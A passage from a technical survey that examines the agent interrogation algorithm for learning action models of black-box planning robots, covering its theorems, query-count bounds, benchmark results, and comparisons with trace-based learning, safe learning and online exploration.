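After the robot has answered three queries, two descriptions are left. They differ only in whether the package must be outside the truck before loading. To separate them, the assessor would need a state where the truck and the package are at l1 and the package is also in the truck. No such state is possible, because a package in the truck doesn't count as being at l1. In state D the package is in the truck, but loading fails there under both descriptions because the package is not at l1. The two descriptions imply the same answer to every query that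 starts from a valid state, so they are functionally equivalent. The assessor can give the user either one, though the user would probably prefer the shorter.

### What the theorems guarantee

Verma and colleagues prove three theorems about the algorithm, and the 2024 report gives fuller proofs. The theorems justify considerable confidence in the method, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real robot.

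The first theorem is that, given a start state and two candidates that differ in one blank, the planning problem has a solution exactly when some plan from that state would separate the candidates. So if some question from that state can separate them, a planner that searches exhaustively will find it, given enough time.

The guarantee covers one start state at a time, and the program tries only the states it has collected, at most 60 for each benchmark. Suppose the robot refuses to load hazardous packages, but none of the collected states contains one. The planner then can't distinguish "must not be hazardous" from "does not matter", so both models remain. This looks like the harmless pair at the end of the load_truck run, but here the difference could matter a great deal. An assessor left with several models should therefore check where they differ and whether the state that would distinguish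 them is really impossible. She can't do this if her program shows her only one of the remaining models.

The second theorem is that the algorithm discards only wrong models. The proof assumes that the system's answers are correct and that the true model is among the candidates. The second assumption requires the candidates to have the right form as well as the right vocabulary. They have a single list of preconditions that must all hold, so they can't express "or".

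Suppose the robot can load a heavy crate if there is a ramp or if there is a forklift. The user has words for both, but no candidate model is right. What the algorithm learns depends on which states it tries first:

- If it first sees loading work with only a ramp and then with only a forklift, it concludes that neither matters. The finished model predicts that the robot can load the crate with no equipment at all.
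- If it first sees loading fail without either and then work with a ramp, the repair step concludes that a ramp is required. From then on, both candidates predict failure wherever there is no ramp, so the planner never proposes a query with only a forklift. The finished model wrongly says that a forklift is not enough.

Neither run produces a contradiction that would warn the assessor. She could find the error by testing the finished model in states the algorithm did not choose, for example with every combination of ramp and forklift.

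The third theorem is that the algorithm always stops, and that every model left at the end is functionally equivalent to the system's true model. The proof is that there are finitely many blanks and each round fills at least one, either by discarding variants or through the repair step.

The method depends on the repair step, which needs a known state in which the failed action works. Verma and colleagues get their states from random walks. A walk provides a suitable state if the robot happened to execute the action and the program kept the state just before it. But random walks are bad at reaching situations that need careful preparation. Suppose an action works only after five particular actions in a row, and the robot has ten to choose from at each step. A random walk gets all five right about once in 100,000 attempts. If the action works in none of the known states, the repair step can't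 fill the blank, and the proof doesn't cover this case.

The success on the benchmarks suggests that 60 states were enough for those problems, but they may not be enough for a real kitchen. A simple precaution is to ask the developer for an example, for each instruction, of a state in which it works. A developer who has tested the system should already have these examples.

The working state must also contain every fact of the failed one, which can make it impossible to find. If loading failed with the package at l2 and requires it at l1, no valid state can meet both conditions. The paper's example avoids this problem because its failed state mentions only the truck. An assessor who works with full descriptions has to leave out the facts about which the candidates make no prediction yet.

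*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) treats the choice of a start state as an intervention, in which the assessor sets a fact herself rather than waiting for it to occur. The paper calls an intervention hard if she can change one fact without changing any others, and soft if other facts change with it. Moving the truck is soft, because a truck that arrives at one place has to leave another. After a soft intervention, she can't always tell which change mattered, as in Sokoban. Sometimes this makes no practical difference, as with the package that can't be in the truck and at l1 at the same time.

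Despite these limits, the third theorem gives the assessor an advantage over older methods of learning by questions. As Verma and Srivastava point out in their 2024 report, AIA doesn't need a teacher who already knows the right answer or a good approximation to it. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987), which learns finite automata (simple machines that move between a fixed number of states), relies on such a teacher. Besides ordinary questions about behaviour, it asks the teacher whether its finished guess is correct. Doing without the teacher is important because anyone who could confirm the model of a black-box robot would hardly need the assessment. But AIA probably avoids the teacher largely because it assumes more. It requires access to the robot's whole state, and the form of the model must be known in advance.

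### Asking the system for the reason

Much of this difficulty arises because the assessor learns from a plan-outcome query where the plan failed but not why. In their 2021 paper on interventions, Verma and Srivastava also describe the action precondition query. The assessor still supplies a start state and a plan, but when an action fails, the answer includes its preconditions. They end each plan with a dummy action that always fails, so that the answer has the same form even when every other action succeeds.

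They estimate two of these queries would be enough for each action. The assessor first asks about a state in which the action is certain to fail, to learn its preconditions, and then about a state in which it works, to learn its effects. She would not need a repair step.

Two queries for each action are not quite enough. Suppose an instruction switches on the truck's lights whether or not they are already on. If they start on, they stay on, and she can't tell that the instruction affects them. If they start off, she can see that effect, but she would miss the effect of an instruction that switches them off. For facts that are not preconditions, she therefore needs at least two successful runs, one with the fact true and one with it false. That is still only three queries for each action.

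The main objection to these queries is that they require too much of the system. A robot that only knows how to carry out instructions has no list of preconditions to give. According to Verma and Srivastava, it would have to try the action in every possible state to work them out, whereas answering a plan-outcome query takes no more actions than the plan contains.

A robot with a built-in planner may have such a list and could answer immediately. But the answer would describe what the planner assumes, which may not be how the robot behaves, as in the safety circuit example.

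## How the number of questions grows with the model

Verma and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of questions that the agent interrogation algorithm (AIA) asks. Every instantiated predicate gives each action two blanks, or pal tuples, so the number of blanks is

$$2 \times |P^*| \times |A|$$

where |P\*| is the number of instantiated predicates and |A| the number of actions. From this they conclude that AIA needs O(|P\*| × |A|) queries. The O means "at most some fixed multiple of", and the paper does not say what the multiple is. If the bound holds, doubling the number of instructions at worst roughly doubles the number of questions, even though it squares the number of candidate models.

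### What makes |P\*| large

A predicate with r slots and an action with m parameters give m^r instantiated predicates, because each slot can hold any of the parameters.

| | Action with 3 parameters | Action with 6 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate with 1 slot | 3 | 6 |
| Predicate with 2 slots | 9 | 36 |
| Predicate with 3 slots | 27 | 216 |

Instructions with many parameters therefore take many questions to assess. If the developer can offer two instructions with three parameters each instead of one with six, a two-slot predicate gives 18 combinations (9 for each instruction) instead of 36.

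Most vocabularies stay well below m^r. The program that Verma and colleagues tested leaves out combinations that use the same parameter twice, which reduces 9 to 6 and 36 to 30. Types, which restrict the kind of object that fits each slot, reduce the number further. Verma and Srivastava give the example of a robot whose only action is to drive a truck from one location to another. The vocabulary has a two-slot predicate for where a truck is and a one-slot predicate for whether a location is blue. The formula gives 9 + 3 = 12 instantiated predicates, but only four put trucks and locations in the right slots, so there are 8 blanks instead of 24.

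The bound does not depend on the number of objects, because the description of load_truck has slots for a package, a truck and a location and is the same for two trucks or two hundred. With 5 trucks, 10 packages and 20 locations, writing a separate description for each combination would give the assessor 1,000 loading actions and 350 propositions (200 for where the packages are, 100 for where the trucks are and 50 for which package is in which truck). Loading alone would then have 700,000 blanks, compared with six in the description with slots.

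This only works if all trucks behave alike. If truck t7 has a broken tail lift, tests with t1 will not reveal it, and the model will be wrong about t7 unless the vocabulary has a predicate such as lift_works(truck). More objects also mean more questions when the actions refer to particular objects. In Marpally's snowman game, each action involved particular squares, so a larger board would have meant more actions and more questions.

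### Counts for twelve systems

Verma and colleagues ran AIA on ten benchmarks from the International Planning Competition and on two games that return images. The percentages below compare the average number of questions with the number of blanks.

| System | Task | Instantiated predicates | Actions | Blanks | Questions | Questions as a share of blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | Carry balls between rooms | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 | 57% |
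| Blocksworld | Stack blocks | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 | 67% |
| Miconic | Run a lift | 10 | 4 | 80 | 39 | 49% |
| Parking | Rearrange parked cars | 18 | 4 | 144 | 63 | 44% |
| Satellite | Point satellites and take pictures | 17 | 5 | 170 | 41 | 24% |
| Logistics | Deliver packages | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 | 31% |
| Termes | Build towers with a robot | 22 | 7 | 308 | 134 | 44% |
| Rovers | Explore a planet | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 | 25% |
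| Freecell | Play a card game | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 | 27% |
| Barman | Mix drinks | 83 | 17 | 2,822 | 357 | 13% |
| Doors (images) | Collect keys | 10 | 2 | 40 | 252 | 630% |
| Sokoban (images) | Push blocks | 35 | 3 | 210 | 201 | 96% |

On the ten competition benchmarks, the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of blanks. Freecell has 67 times as many blanks as Gripper but took only 31 times as many questions. A power law fitted to all ten benchmarks has an exponent of about 0.73, so doubling the number of blanks increases the number of questions by roughly two thirds. The fit is only a rough guide because it uses ten points from ten very different tasks.

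AIA can ask fewer questions than there are blanks because one successful run often settles several blanks. In the load_truck example, three queries settled six. But the formula also overstates the number of blanks, because it combines every instantiated predicate with every action, whether or not they fit. Gripper's total of 30 includes blanks for whether a ball affects the robot's movement between rooms, although the move action has no parameter for a ball. If types decide what fits, as Gripper's low count of 5 instantiated predicates suggests, only 20 of the 30 blanks are real, and the number of queries is 85% of the number of blanks instead of 57%. Barman's low figure probably has a similar cause, because with 17 different actions, more predicates are likely to fit only a few of them.

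Verma and Srivastava say these figures prove their hypothesis that the number of queries grows with the number of pal tuples. The trend supports them, but Satellite took fewer questions than Blocksworld despite having more than twice as many blanks. Barman has the most blanks but took fewer questions than Rovers or Freecell. A better test would add predicates to a single benchmark and count the questions each time.

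### Why Doors took 252 questions

After stating the bound, Verma and colleagues remark that in their experiments they "never generate so many queries". This is true of the ten competition benchmarks and, narrowly, of Sokoban, but not of Doors, which took more than six questions for each blank. The 2024 report repeats the remark, again alongside the figures for Doors.

The Doors result is consistent with the bound, which allows any fixed multiple, but it shows that the multiple can be much larger than the other results suggest. Neither paper explains the Doors number, but several steps of the algorithm can add questions: the three comparisons between modes for each blank and, after a failure, the search through up to 60 start states and the repair checks.

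These steps give a rough ceiling. The comparisons take at most three queries for each of the 2 × |P\*| × |A| blanks. If each repair check settles one precondition, the checks add at most |P\*| × |A|. Trying every action once in each of 60 start states adds 60 × |A|. The total is

$$7 \times |P^*| \times |A| + 60 \times |A|$$

For Doors, the formula gives 140 + 120 = 260 questions, slightly more than the 252 that the experiment took. The match may be a coincidence, because the formula gives 285 for Gripper, which took 17. But the comparisons can account for at most 120 of the 252 questions, so the repair step probably caused many of the others. Both games also have many impossible states, which make it harder to change one fact at a time.

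Even this upper bound can be too low. A failed action may need testing with several different objects. The repair step, as the paper describes it, also adds every extra fact in the working state. If the simulated depot holds 50 other packages, those facts could include all their positions, so the number of questions would depend on the number of objects. An assessor can avoid this by testing only facts about the objects that the action uses.

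The algorithm also repeats its comparisons for every model that is still possible. If two modes of a blank are functionally equivalent, it keeps both models, so ten such blanks leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models. Most of the repeated queries would probably be identical, and AIA stores the answers, so the robot would have to answer few extra queries. But the planning program would still have to run for each model.

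### The fewest tests an assessor could hope for

We can judge these numbers by working out how few tests would be enough under ideal conditions. Suppose n facts could matter to an action, the assessor knows one state in which the action works, and she can change any fact without affecting the others. She first runs the action in that state. Then, for each fact in turn, she changes it, runs the action again, and changes it back.

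If the action fails after she changes a fact, that fact is a precondition. The first run shows what the action does to it, because the action never works when the fact has the other value. If the action still works, the fact is not a precondition, and the assessor has now seen one run that started with it true and one that started with it false:

| Result when the fact starts true | Result when it starts false | Effect |
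|---|---|---|
| True | True | Makes it true |
| False | False | Makes it false |
| True | False | Leaves it alone |

So n + 1 runs determine all the preconditions and effects of one action. For load_truck with three facts, that would be four runs. The earlier example used three runs but left one blank undecided.

No method can improve on this in the worst case. Suppose the action requires all n facts. To show that it requires the fifth, the assessor must see the action fail in a state where only that fact has changed. Each test shows only whether the action works, so if she changed the fifth and seventh facts together, the failure could be due to the seventh alone. She therefore needs a separate test for each fact.

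She can save many tests when the action requires only a few of the facts. Suppose it requires 3 out of 100. She changes all 100 at once, and the action fails. By repeatedly halving the set of changed facts, she finds one precondition in at most seven more tests. She then leaves that fact unchanged, changes the other 99, and starts again. After she has found all three, she changes the other 97 together and the action works, so none of them is a precondition. The same run shows the action's effects on these 97 facts, because she has now seen each of them start true and start false. In total she needs at most 26 runs, including the first, instead of 101. Statisticians call this group testing. It works only if the simulator accepts states with many changed facts, and a state with every fact reversed is rarely possible.

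For a whole model, changing one fact at a time takes |A| × (|P\*| + 1) runs. AIA compares well with this on most of the benchmarks. It took fewer questions than the formula gives for Gripper (17 against 18), Logistics (68 against 114) and Barman (357 against 1,428). It took slightly more for Blocksworld (48 against 40) and far more for the image games (201 against 108 for Sokoban, and 252 against 22 for Doors). The comparison is slightly unfair to both methods. AIA doesn't start with a working state for each action, but its questions can contain up to three steps, and the formula counts many combinations that don't fit.

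An assessor can use the same arithmetic to plan her work. The model of a kitchen robot with 15 instructions and 40 instantiated predicates has 1,200 blanks and would need 15 × 41 = 615 runs. AIA would ask about 150 to 800 questions at the rates of the competition benchmarks, and about 7,600 at the rate for Doors. If a person set up each run by hand and each took five minutes, 615 runs would take about 51 hours.

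### Finding the first success

If the assessor doesn't already know a state in which the action works, she may need far more tests. Suppose the action depends on all n facts and she doesn't know which must be true and which false. The action works in only one of the 2^n states, and each failure rules out only the state she tried. With 20 facts, there are about a million states. In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), Dana Angluin proved more generally that finding one hidden item among N by asking whether particular guesses are right takes N − 1 questions in the worst case.

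Most actions have fewer preconditions than that. If each of an action's k preconditions is true in half of all states, independently of the others, a random state satisfies them all once in 2^k tries on average.

| Preconditions | Average number of tries | Chance that at least one of 60 random states works |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Over 99.9% |
| 6 | 64 | 61% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.006% |

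A fact may be true much less than half the time. In a depot with 20 locations, a given truck is at a given location about one time in 20, which makes a random success rarer. But the assessor can usually choose which objects to use, so she can test loading wherever she finds a truck and a package together. Still, the 60 start states in the experiments should be plenty for actions with three preconditions and almost useless for actions with ten, unless the random walks happen to reach the right situations unusually often.

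Walsh and Littman (2008), in *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions*, studied the same difficulty for a learner that interacts with its environment a limited number of times. They showed that it can't efficiently learn STRIPS actions in general from raw experience, but it can if the number of preconditions is limited. With 20 facts there are 3²⁰ possible lists of preconditions, about 3.5 billion, but only 9,921 have three preconditions or fewer.

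Walsh and Littman also showed that the learner does not need this limit if a teacher provides a solution trace, a recording of a plan that reaches a goal, whenever the learner asks for one. Each trace contains states in which the actions worked, and the procedure with n + 1 runs needs such states to start. This is another reason to ask the developer for working examples, since one example can replace a million random attempts.

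The negative result shows that STRIPS actions are hard to learn, while AIA's bound shows that the number of questions grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The two are consistent because AIA can set the start state, and the experimenters gathered the start states beforehand. The bound doesn't include the work of gathering them or cover the case where none of them works.

*Autonomous Learning of Action Models for Planning* (Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern, 2011) instead counts faulty plans in one setting and planning attempts in another. In the first setting, the learner receives planning problems, makes plans with its current model and tries them in a simulator. The aim is to limit the number of faulty plans to a polynomial, such as n² or n³, rather than an exponential like 2^n. In the second setting, the learner has to design its own problems, and the aim is to limit the number of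 planning attempts in the same way.

Mehta and colleagues reduce both settings to learning a yes-or-no rule with one-sided error, where all the learner's mistakes are of the same kind. For example, a cautious learner can start by assuming that every fact true in a state where the action worked is a precondition, then drop any fact the action turns out to work without. Its only mistakes are predicting failure when the action would have worked. After each mistake it drops at least one false precondition, so with n facts it makes at most n mistakes.

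A limit on mistakes is more useful for a robot that learns while it works than for an assessor. The robot can make a thousand successful deliveries without adding to its count of mistakes, but an assessor has to spend effort on every test, whatever the outcome. The results still support the main point about AIA, that learning a model of this form need not take an exponential number of attempts if the learner can choose what to try.

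### Learning an automaton instead

The assessor could also treat the robot as a finite automaton and use Angluin's L\* algorithm, which needs a teacher to check each finished guess, a step called an equivalence query. Irie, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata*, note that L\* needs only a polynomial number of queries.

That number depends on the number of states, however, and a system with n independent propositions has 2^n of them. Consider a delivery company with 3 trucks, 10 packages and 20 locations. Each truck can be in 20 places and each package in 23 (20 locations or 3 trucks), which gives

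$$20^3 \times 23^{10} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{17}$$

states. An automaton has to represent every one of them that leads to different behaviour. AIA learned the Logistics model with 68 questions because it assumes that loading works in the same way for every package and that other packages make no difference unless a precondition mentions them.

Irie and colleagues extend this kind of learning to systems with an unlimited range of inputs. They use Mealy automata, which produce an output at each step, much as a robot reports its result after each instruction. The algorithm groups inputs by conditions instead of listing them. Suppose a system takes numbers as input and treats 2, 7 and 10 in one way and 5 in another. Under one of their grouping rules, the algorithm guesses that numbers from 5 up to, but not including, 7 belong to the second group and all others to the first. If the guess is wrong,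 an equivalence query produces a counterexample that the algorithm uses to correct it. For a lifting robot, the algorithm could find the weight at which the robot starts to refuse crates, whereas an action model can only use the definition of "heavy" already in the user's vocabulary.

They prove that the number of equivalence queries grows at most in proportion to the number of states. An earlier analysis of a related algorithm had given a limit that grows with the square of that number. In their experiments, the algorithm needed far fewer queries than its theoretical limit. But grouping the inputs doesn't reduce the number of states, so the delivery company would still have too many states to learn.

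Automata have the advantage when the system is small and something important is missing from the vocabulary. The truck in the earlier example shuttles between two locations and has enough fuel for four trips. An automaton can describe it with five states, one for each number of trips left from zero to four, whereas an action model would need a predicate for fuel. L\* does not name the states, however, so the customer would have to work out that they stand for fuel.

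### Conditions that an ordinary action model cannot express

The n + 1 runs are enough only if an action requires every fact in a plain list. If the assessor starts with both a ramp and a forklift for the crate that needs either one, and removes one at a time, she concludes that neither matters. To discover the "or", she has to remove both at once. With 20 facts there are 190 pairs to test, and if three alternatives are possible there are also 1,140 triples. If the condition can take any form, she has to try all 2^n states, since any one of them could be an exception.

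A limit on how complicated the condition can be helps here too. Huang and Jin (2025), in *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees*, learn conditions in the form of decision trees, where each node tests one fact and the result determines which fact to test next. Their method chooses each question so that about half of the remaining trees predict "yes" and half "no". If every question halves the number of trees, the learner needs about log₂ of the number it started with. For n facts and trees of depth d, that number is

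$$n^{2^d - 1} \times 2^{2^d}$$

The worked example has three facts and depth 2, which allows 432 trees. The hidden tree tests the third fact first. If that fact is true, the answer depends on the first fact, and otherwise on the second. For example, a robot could need a forklift for heavy crates and a free hand for light ones. A plain list of preconditions could not express this kind of rule. The method found the hidden tree with seven questions.

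This saves only one question over asking about every combination, because three facts have only eight combinations. The largest test, with five facts and depth 4, has the same problem. There are about 2 × 10¹⁵ trees, and log₂ of that is 51, but there are only 32 possible questions. The approach becomes useful with many facts and a shallow tree. With 20 facts and depth 2, there are 128,000 trees, so 17 well-chosen questions could be enough, compared with a million combinations. However, the algorithm estimates the value of every unasked question before choosing one, so with 20 facts it would make about a million estimates in each round.

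The remaining candidates are easier to track for ordinary action models. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) maintains a compact representation of the version space, the set of all preconditions and effects that fit the demonstrations so far. An assessor could use this record to see what is still undecided without listing billions of models.

Conditional effects can bring back the exponential search even for actions that never fail. Suppose a robot can always put a package down, but the contents break if they are fragile and the floor is hard. If the assessor starts with a sturdy package on a soft floor and changes one fact at a time, nothing breaks. She first has to find a state that meets both conditions. For an effect with k conditions, this again takes 2^k random tries on average. Once she has seen something break, she can change one fact at a time as before. She can also study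 many effects in the same runs, because she sees the whole final state each time.

AIA also can't describe a light switch, which turns the light off if it is on and on if it is off. None of the three modes for an effect fits both cases. Two runs are enough to produce a contradiction that reveals this problem, whereas breakages can stay hidden for a long time.

Hidden facts are harder to handle, because the assessor can neither set nor check them. With h hidden facts, up to 2^h different situations can look the same to her, and she can tell them apart only by what happens later in a plan. *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (Amir and Chang, 2008) gives exact algorithms for learning preconditions and effects from partial observations over time. But these algorithms use recorded observations and don't choose questions, so AIA's bound doesn't apply to their setting. Random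 outcomes also increase the number of questions, since the assessor has to repeat each question to estimate a probability.

### When the planning program takes most of the time

Verma and Srivastava acknowledge that the bound leaves out the computation for answering queries and evaluating responses. It also leaves out the computation for finding the queries, which can take longer than everything else. AIA averaged between 5 and 25 milliseconds per query on nine of the ten competition benchmarks and 2.24 seconds on Freecell.

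A query for Freecell took about 440 times as long as one for Rovers, although the two models are similar in size. Freecell has 100 instantiated predicates and 10 actions, and Rovers has 82 and 9. This is probably because the planner works with particular objects, even though the finished model does not mention them. An action with m parameters in a world of o objects has up to o^m versions. With 10 objects, that is 1,000 versions for three parameters and a million for six. A pack of cards has 52 objects, and describing a single Freecell move takes several cards and their values. Types and the rules of the game exclude most combinations, but the planner still has many moves to consider.

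The assessor can save time by setting up the simulator with as few objects as possible, for example two trucks, two packages and three locations, since the number of objects doesn't change the model. She needs enough for every action to be possible and for different parameters to stand for different objects. She should then test the finished model in a world with more objects, in case the robot behaves differently there.

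The average time per query can also be misleading. For Freecell, Verma and colleagues report an average of 2.24 seconds and a variance of 33.4, also given in seconds. Whatever the exact unit, the spread is larger than the average, so some queries or runs must have taken much longer than others. They say that the low variance in time per query shows that their method is stable, which is a fair description of most of the benchmarks but not of Freecell.

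When two candidate models are functionally equivalent, the search ends without a query, and AIA can move on only after the planner has exhausted every possibility from each start state. If the program is stuck on one blank, the candidates may therefore differ there only in a way that doesn't matter. An assessor could set a time limit and come back to the blank later, but if she gives up on it, she loses the guarantee that the remaining models are equivalent.

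## Questions, recordings or free exploration

The agent interrogation algorithm (AIA) needs a simulator that the assessor can set to any state she chooses, and not every developer will supply one. She might instead have a year of delivery logs, or a robot that follows her instructions but that she can't return to an earlier state. Some algorithms learn from logs, which contain only what the robot did in its ordinary work. Others explore online, choosing each action but starting from whatever state the last one left the robot in.

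### Learning from recordings

A trace is a recorded sequence of states and actions. Ideally it shows every relevant fact before and after each action, but many traces are incomplete. Three well-known programs handle the gaps in different ways.

Yang and colleagues' program ARMS extracts weighted constraints from the recorded plans, according to *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala, Stern and Juba, 2024). For example, if driving often comes just before unloading, driving probably achieves something that unloading needs. A solver looks for the model that maximizes the total weight of the satisfied constraints. That model may violate some constraints, so it can contradict part of the data.

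LOCM learns from the names of the actions and the objects they involve, without any states. According to *Online Action Recognition* (2020), it computes a finite-state machine for each sort of object. For example, if the robot in the logs always alternates between loading and unloading each package, a package must have at least two conditions, one in which the robot can load it and one in which the robot can unload it. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) describes LOCM as a heuristic algorithm whose scope is not clear.

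FAMA, which Aineto, Celorrio and Onaindia published in 2019, turns learning into a planning problem. An ordinary planning program solves it, and the solution gives a model that accounts for the recordings. FAMA works even when actions and states are missing from a recording, as long as the first and last states are correct. It also assumes that no action requires a fact to be false.

None of the three guarantees that an action will work whenever the learned model allows it.

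### What the comparison with FAMA shows

Verma and colleagues compared AIA with FAMA on their ten competition benchmarks. They gave FAMA random traces, each with a start state, a final state and three actions, to match the number of actions in AIA's longest questions. They measured accuracy as the fraction of the true model's palm tuples that a program had learned correctly.

AIA took less time per query and converged more steadily. FAMA sometimes came close to the right model sooner, but its accuracy then rose and fell as Verma and colleagues added traces, so nobody could have told when to stop. They kept adding traces until FAMA ran out of memory. They explain that FAMA adds spurious palm tuples when the traces do not cover everything the system can do.

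On four of the ten benchmarks, FAMA failed for other reasons. It ran out of memory on Freecell and Barman (AIA was slow on Freecell too), and it produced an incorrect planning problem on Logistics. It could not learn Termes because that model has negative preconditions, and FAMA assumes there are none. These failures are a good reason not to use FAMA on such systems, but they are weak evidence about the merits of asking questions.

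The bigger problem is that the two programs differed in both their data and their method of learning. AIA chose its questions, while FAMA received random traces. If FAMA had received AIA's questions and answers, its accuracy might have stabilized or kept oscillating. AIA also learns from failed actions, whereas a trace, as Verma and Srivastava define it in their 2024 report, contains only actions that worked. They say the results prove that AIA needs fewer queries than programs that learn from observation. That claim is too strong, because they tested AIA against only one such program, FAMA, which was sometimes quicker to reach a nearly correct model.

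The accuracy measure can overstate or understate how good a learned model is. With the three-fact vocabulary, load_truck has six blanks, two of which should be "absent". A model that puts "absent" everywhere therefore scores 2 out of 6 without any learning, and it would score higher in a large model where most facts are irrelevant to most actions. A model that answers every question correctly can still score only 5 out of 6, because it may differ from the true model in a blank that makes no practical difference.

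### A requirement or a coincidence

Verma and Srivastava also make an argument against recordings that doesn't depend on FAMA. The user of their driving robot has a word for whether a location is blue. If all the recorded trips started from blue locations, the recordings would fit a model in which driving requires a blue location just as well as one in which the colour doesn't matter, however many trips were recorded.

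Some programs avoid this mistake by removing all static predicates, which are those that no action changes, from the preconditions. But a static predicate can be a real requirement, such as a road between the two locations. Verma and Srivastava point out that this method also fails if the robot can paint locations, because colour is then no longer static. Recordings can also leave a real requirement in doubt. If all the recorded trips were within one city, a learner can't tell whether the two locations have to be in the same city.

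An assessor who can set the state can find out with one question whether the location's colour matters for driving. She puts the truck at a red location, changes nothing else, and tells the robot to drive. If the truck moves, the colour doesn't matter. If it stays put, driving requires a blue location.

A recording of one successful trip from a red location would have ruled out the requirement just as well. Recordings are much less useful for confirming a requirement, because that takes a failed action, and a robot with a competent planner rarely attempts actions that fail.

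AIA doesn't automatically do better. If every location in the simulated world is blue and the robot can't paint, then, as with the hazardous packages earlier, AIA can't tell whether the colour matters until the assessor sets up a red location.

Verma and Srivastava go further and state a theorem that the model AIA learns is causally sound and complete. Sound means that every causal relationship in the learned model also holds in the true one, and complete means that the learned model misses none. They take their definition of a cause from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Roughly, a fact causes an outcome if three conditions hold:

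- The fact and the outcome both occurred.
- Changing the fact, while holding some other facts at their actual values, would have changed the outcome.
- The stated cause includes nothing superfluous.

For example, the package being at l1 is a cause of its ending up in the truck, because loading would have failed if the package had been somewhere else.

The proof has a gap. It relies on the earlier theorem about AIA to conclude that the learned model contains "exactly the same palm tuples" as the true one. But that theorem establishes only that the models are functionally equivalent, and functionally equivalent models can contain different palm tuples. The load_truck example ended with two such models, one that requires the package not to be in the truck already and one that does not. Halpern's second condition allows us to hold the package's position at l1 and also put it in the truck, and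 then the first model predicts that loading fails and the second that it works. The models therefore differ on whether the package's absence from the truck is a cause of successful loading, so at most one of them can be causally correct.

If we allow only changes that lead to possible states, functionally equivalent models probably agree about causes, because they predict the same result after every change. This weaker claim is enough for the customer, provided that whatever is impossible in the simulator is also impossible in her house.

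### Keeping every precondition that might be real

Some recordings come from settings where a failed action would have serious consequences. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) give the example of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body and cannot make a new plan if the first one fails. Their method assumes that an action requires every condition that was present each time it was recorded, until a recording shows the action succeeding without that condition.

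The method looks at every recorded run of an action a, with the state s before it and the state s′ after it. A fact can be a precondition only if it held before every run. A fact that changed must be an effect, and nothing can be an effect unless it held after every run. In symbols:

$$\emptyset \subseteq \text{pre}(a) \subseteq \bigcap s \qquad\qquad \bigcup (s' \setminus s) \subseteq \text{eff}(a) \subseteq \bigcap s'$$

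Stern and Juba use the largest possible set of preconditions and the smallest possible set of effects. In their example, a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package there, takes it to C and unloads it. In the model learned from this one trace, driving from A to B requires the package to be at B. A second trace, with the package elsewhere, removes the requirement.

They prove that the resulting model is safe, meaning that any action it allows will work and have exactly the predicted result. Leaving out effects that nobody has seen doesn't break this guarantee. Suppose loading switches on the lights, but the lights were already on in every recording. The model leaves out this effect, but it also lists "lights on" as a precondition, so it allows loading only when the missing effect makes no difference.

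The price is that the model may allow too little. Stern and Juba give a number of traces that is enough to keep this problem small:

$$m \geq \frac{(2 \ln d)\,|A|}{\epsilon}\left(|X| + \log_2 \frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of variables that describe the state, and d is the largest number of values a variable can have. The assessor chooses ε and δ. She accepts that the planner may fail to find a plan for up to a share ε of solvable problems, and that there is a probability of up to δ that the traces are too unrepresentative to keep failures within that limit.

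The example with one truck, one package and three locations has two variables, where the truck is and where the package is. The package can be in four places, including the truck, so d = 4. The method treats each combination of objects as a separate action, which gives 6 ways to drive, 3 ways to pick up the package and 3 ways to unload it, or 12 actions. With ε and δ both at 5%,

$$m \geq \frac{2 \times 1.386 \times 12}{0.05} \times (2 + 8.9) \approx 7{,}300.$$

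That is a lot for a world with only 12 states, where an assessor with a simulator could try every action in every state with 144 runs. The formula gives such a high number partly because the guarantee has to hold however the traces arise, even if some actions rarely appear in them. For the delivery company with 3 trucks, 10 packages and 20 locations, which has 2,340 actions, the formula gives about 8.7 million traces. Far fewer may be enough in practice.

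The 5% in the guarantee applies only to problems from the same source as the traces. If the logs cover weekday deliveries in town, it does not apply to weekend deliveries in the country. If the planner that produced the traces could solve only some of the solvable problems, the guarantee is relative to the problems it could solve. The guarantee is also only about finding plans that work, so the model can still contain false preconditions. Safety does not depend on the number of traces, but it requires that the traces record every intermediate state correctly and that actions have fixed results.

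*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) extends the method to actions with parameters, so a recording of one truck can also be evidence about another. Mordoch and colleagues added conditional effects in 2024.

Verma and Srivastava mention safe learning in their 2024 report just before saying that the accuracy of "such approaches" oscillates. They tested only FAMA, and the criticism doesn't apply to safe learning. As correct recordings accumulate, safe learning can only remove false preconditions and add real effects, so its accuracy can't fall.

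The word "safe" could mislead an assessor, because it means that the model's plans work. Suppose she wants to know whether a household robot could open the medicine cabinet. If no recording shows the robot doing it, the safe model implies that it can't, and it would be dangerous to believe that wrongly. For this question she needs an optimistic model, which allows everything the recordings have not ruled out. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* describes how to build both kinds from the same demonstrations. If the true model contains a plan for some goal, the optimistic one does too, so she can conclude that no plan exists when the optimistic model has none. A plan found in the optimistic model may not work, though failed demonstrations help to narrow that model down. If only the optimistic model has a plan, she needs more data.

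### Letting a program explore

Online exploration needs no logs and no way to set the state. GLIB, short for goal-literal babbling, is one of the simplest methods. Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2020), in *GLIB*, took the idea from human curiosity. As *Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning* (2025) describes the method, the program repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random goal that it has not tried before, such as having package p1 in truck t2.
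2. Look for a plan to reach the goal with the model learned so far.
3. Carry out the plan until it is finished or an action fails, and correct the model from the results.
4. If several attempts produce no plan, take a random action instead.

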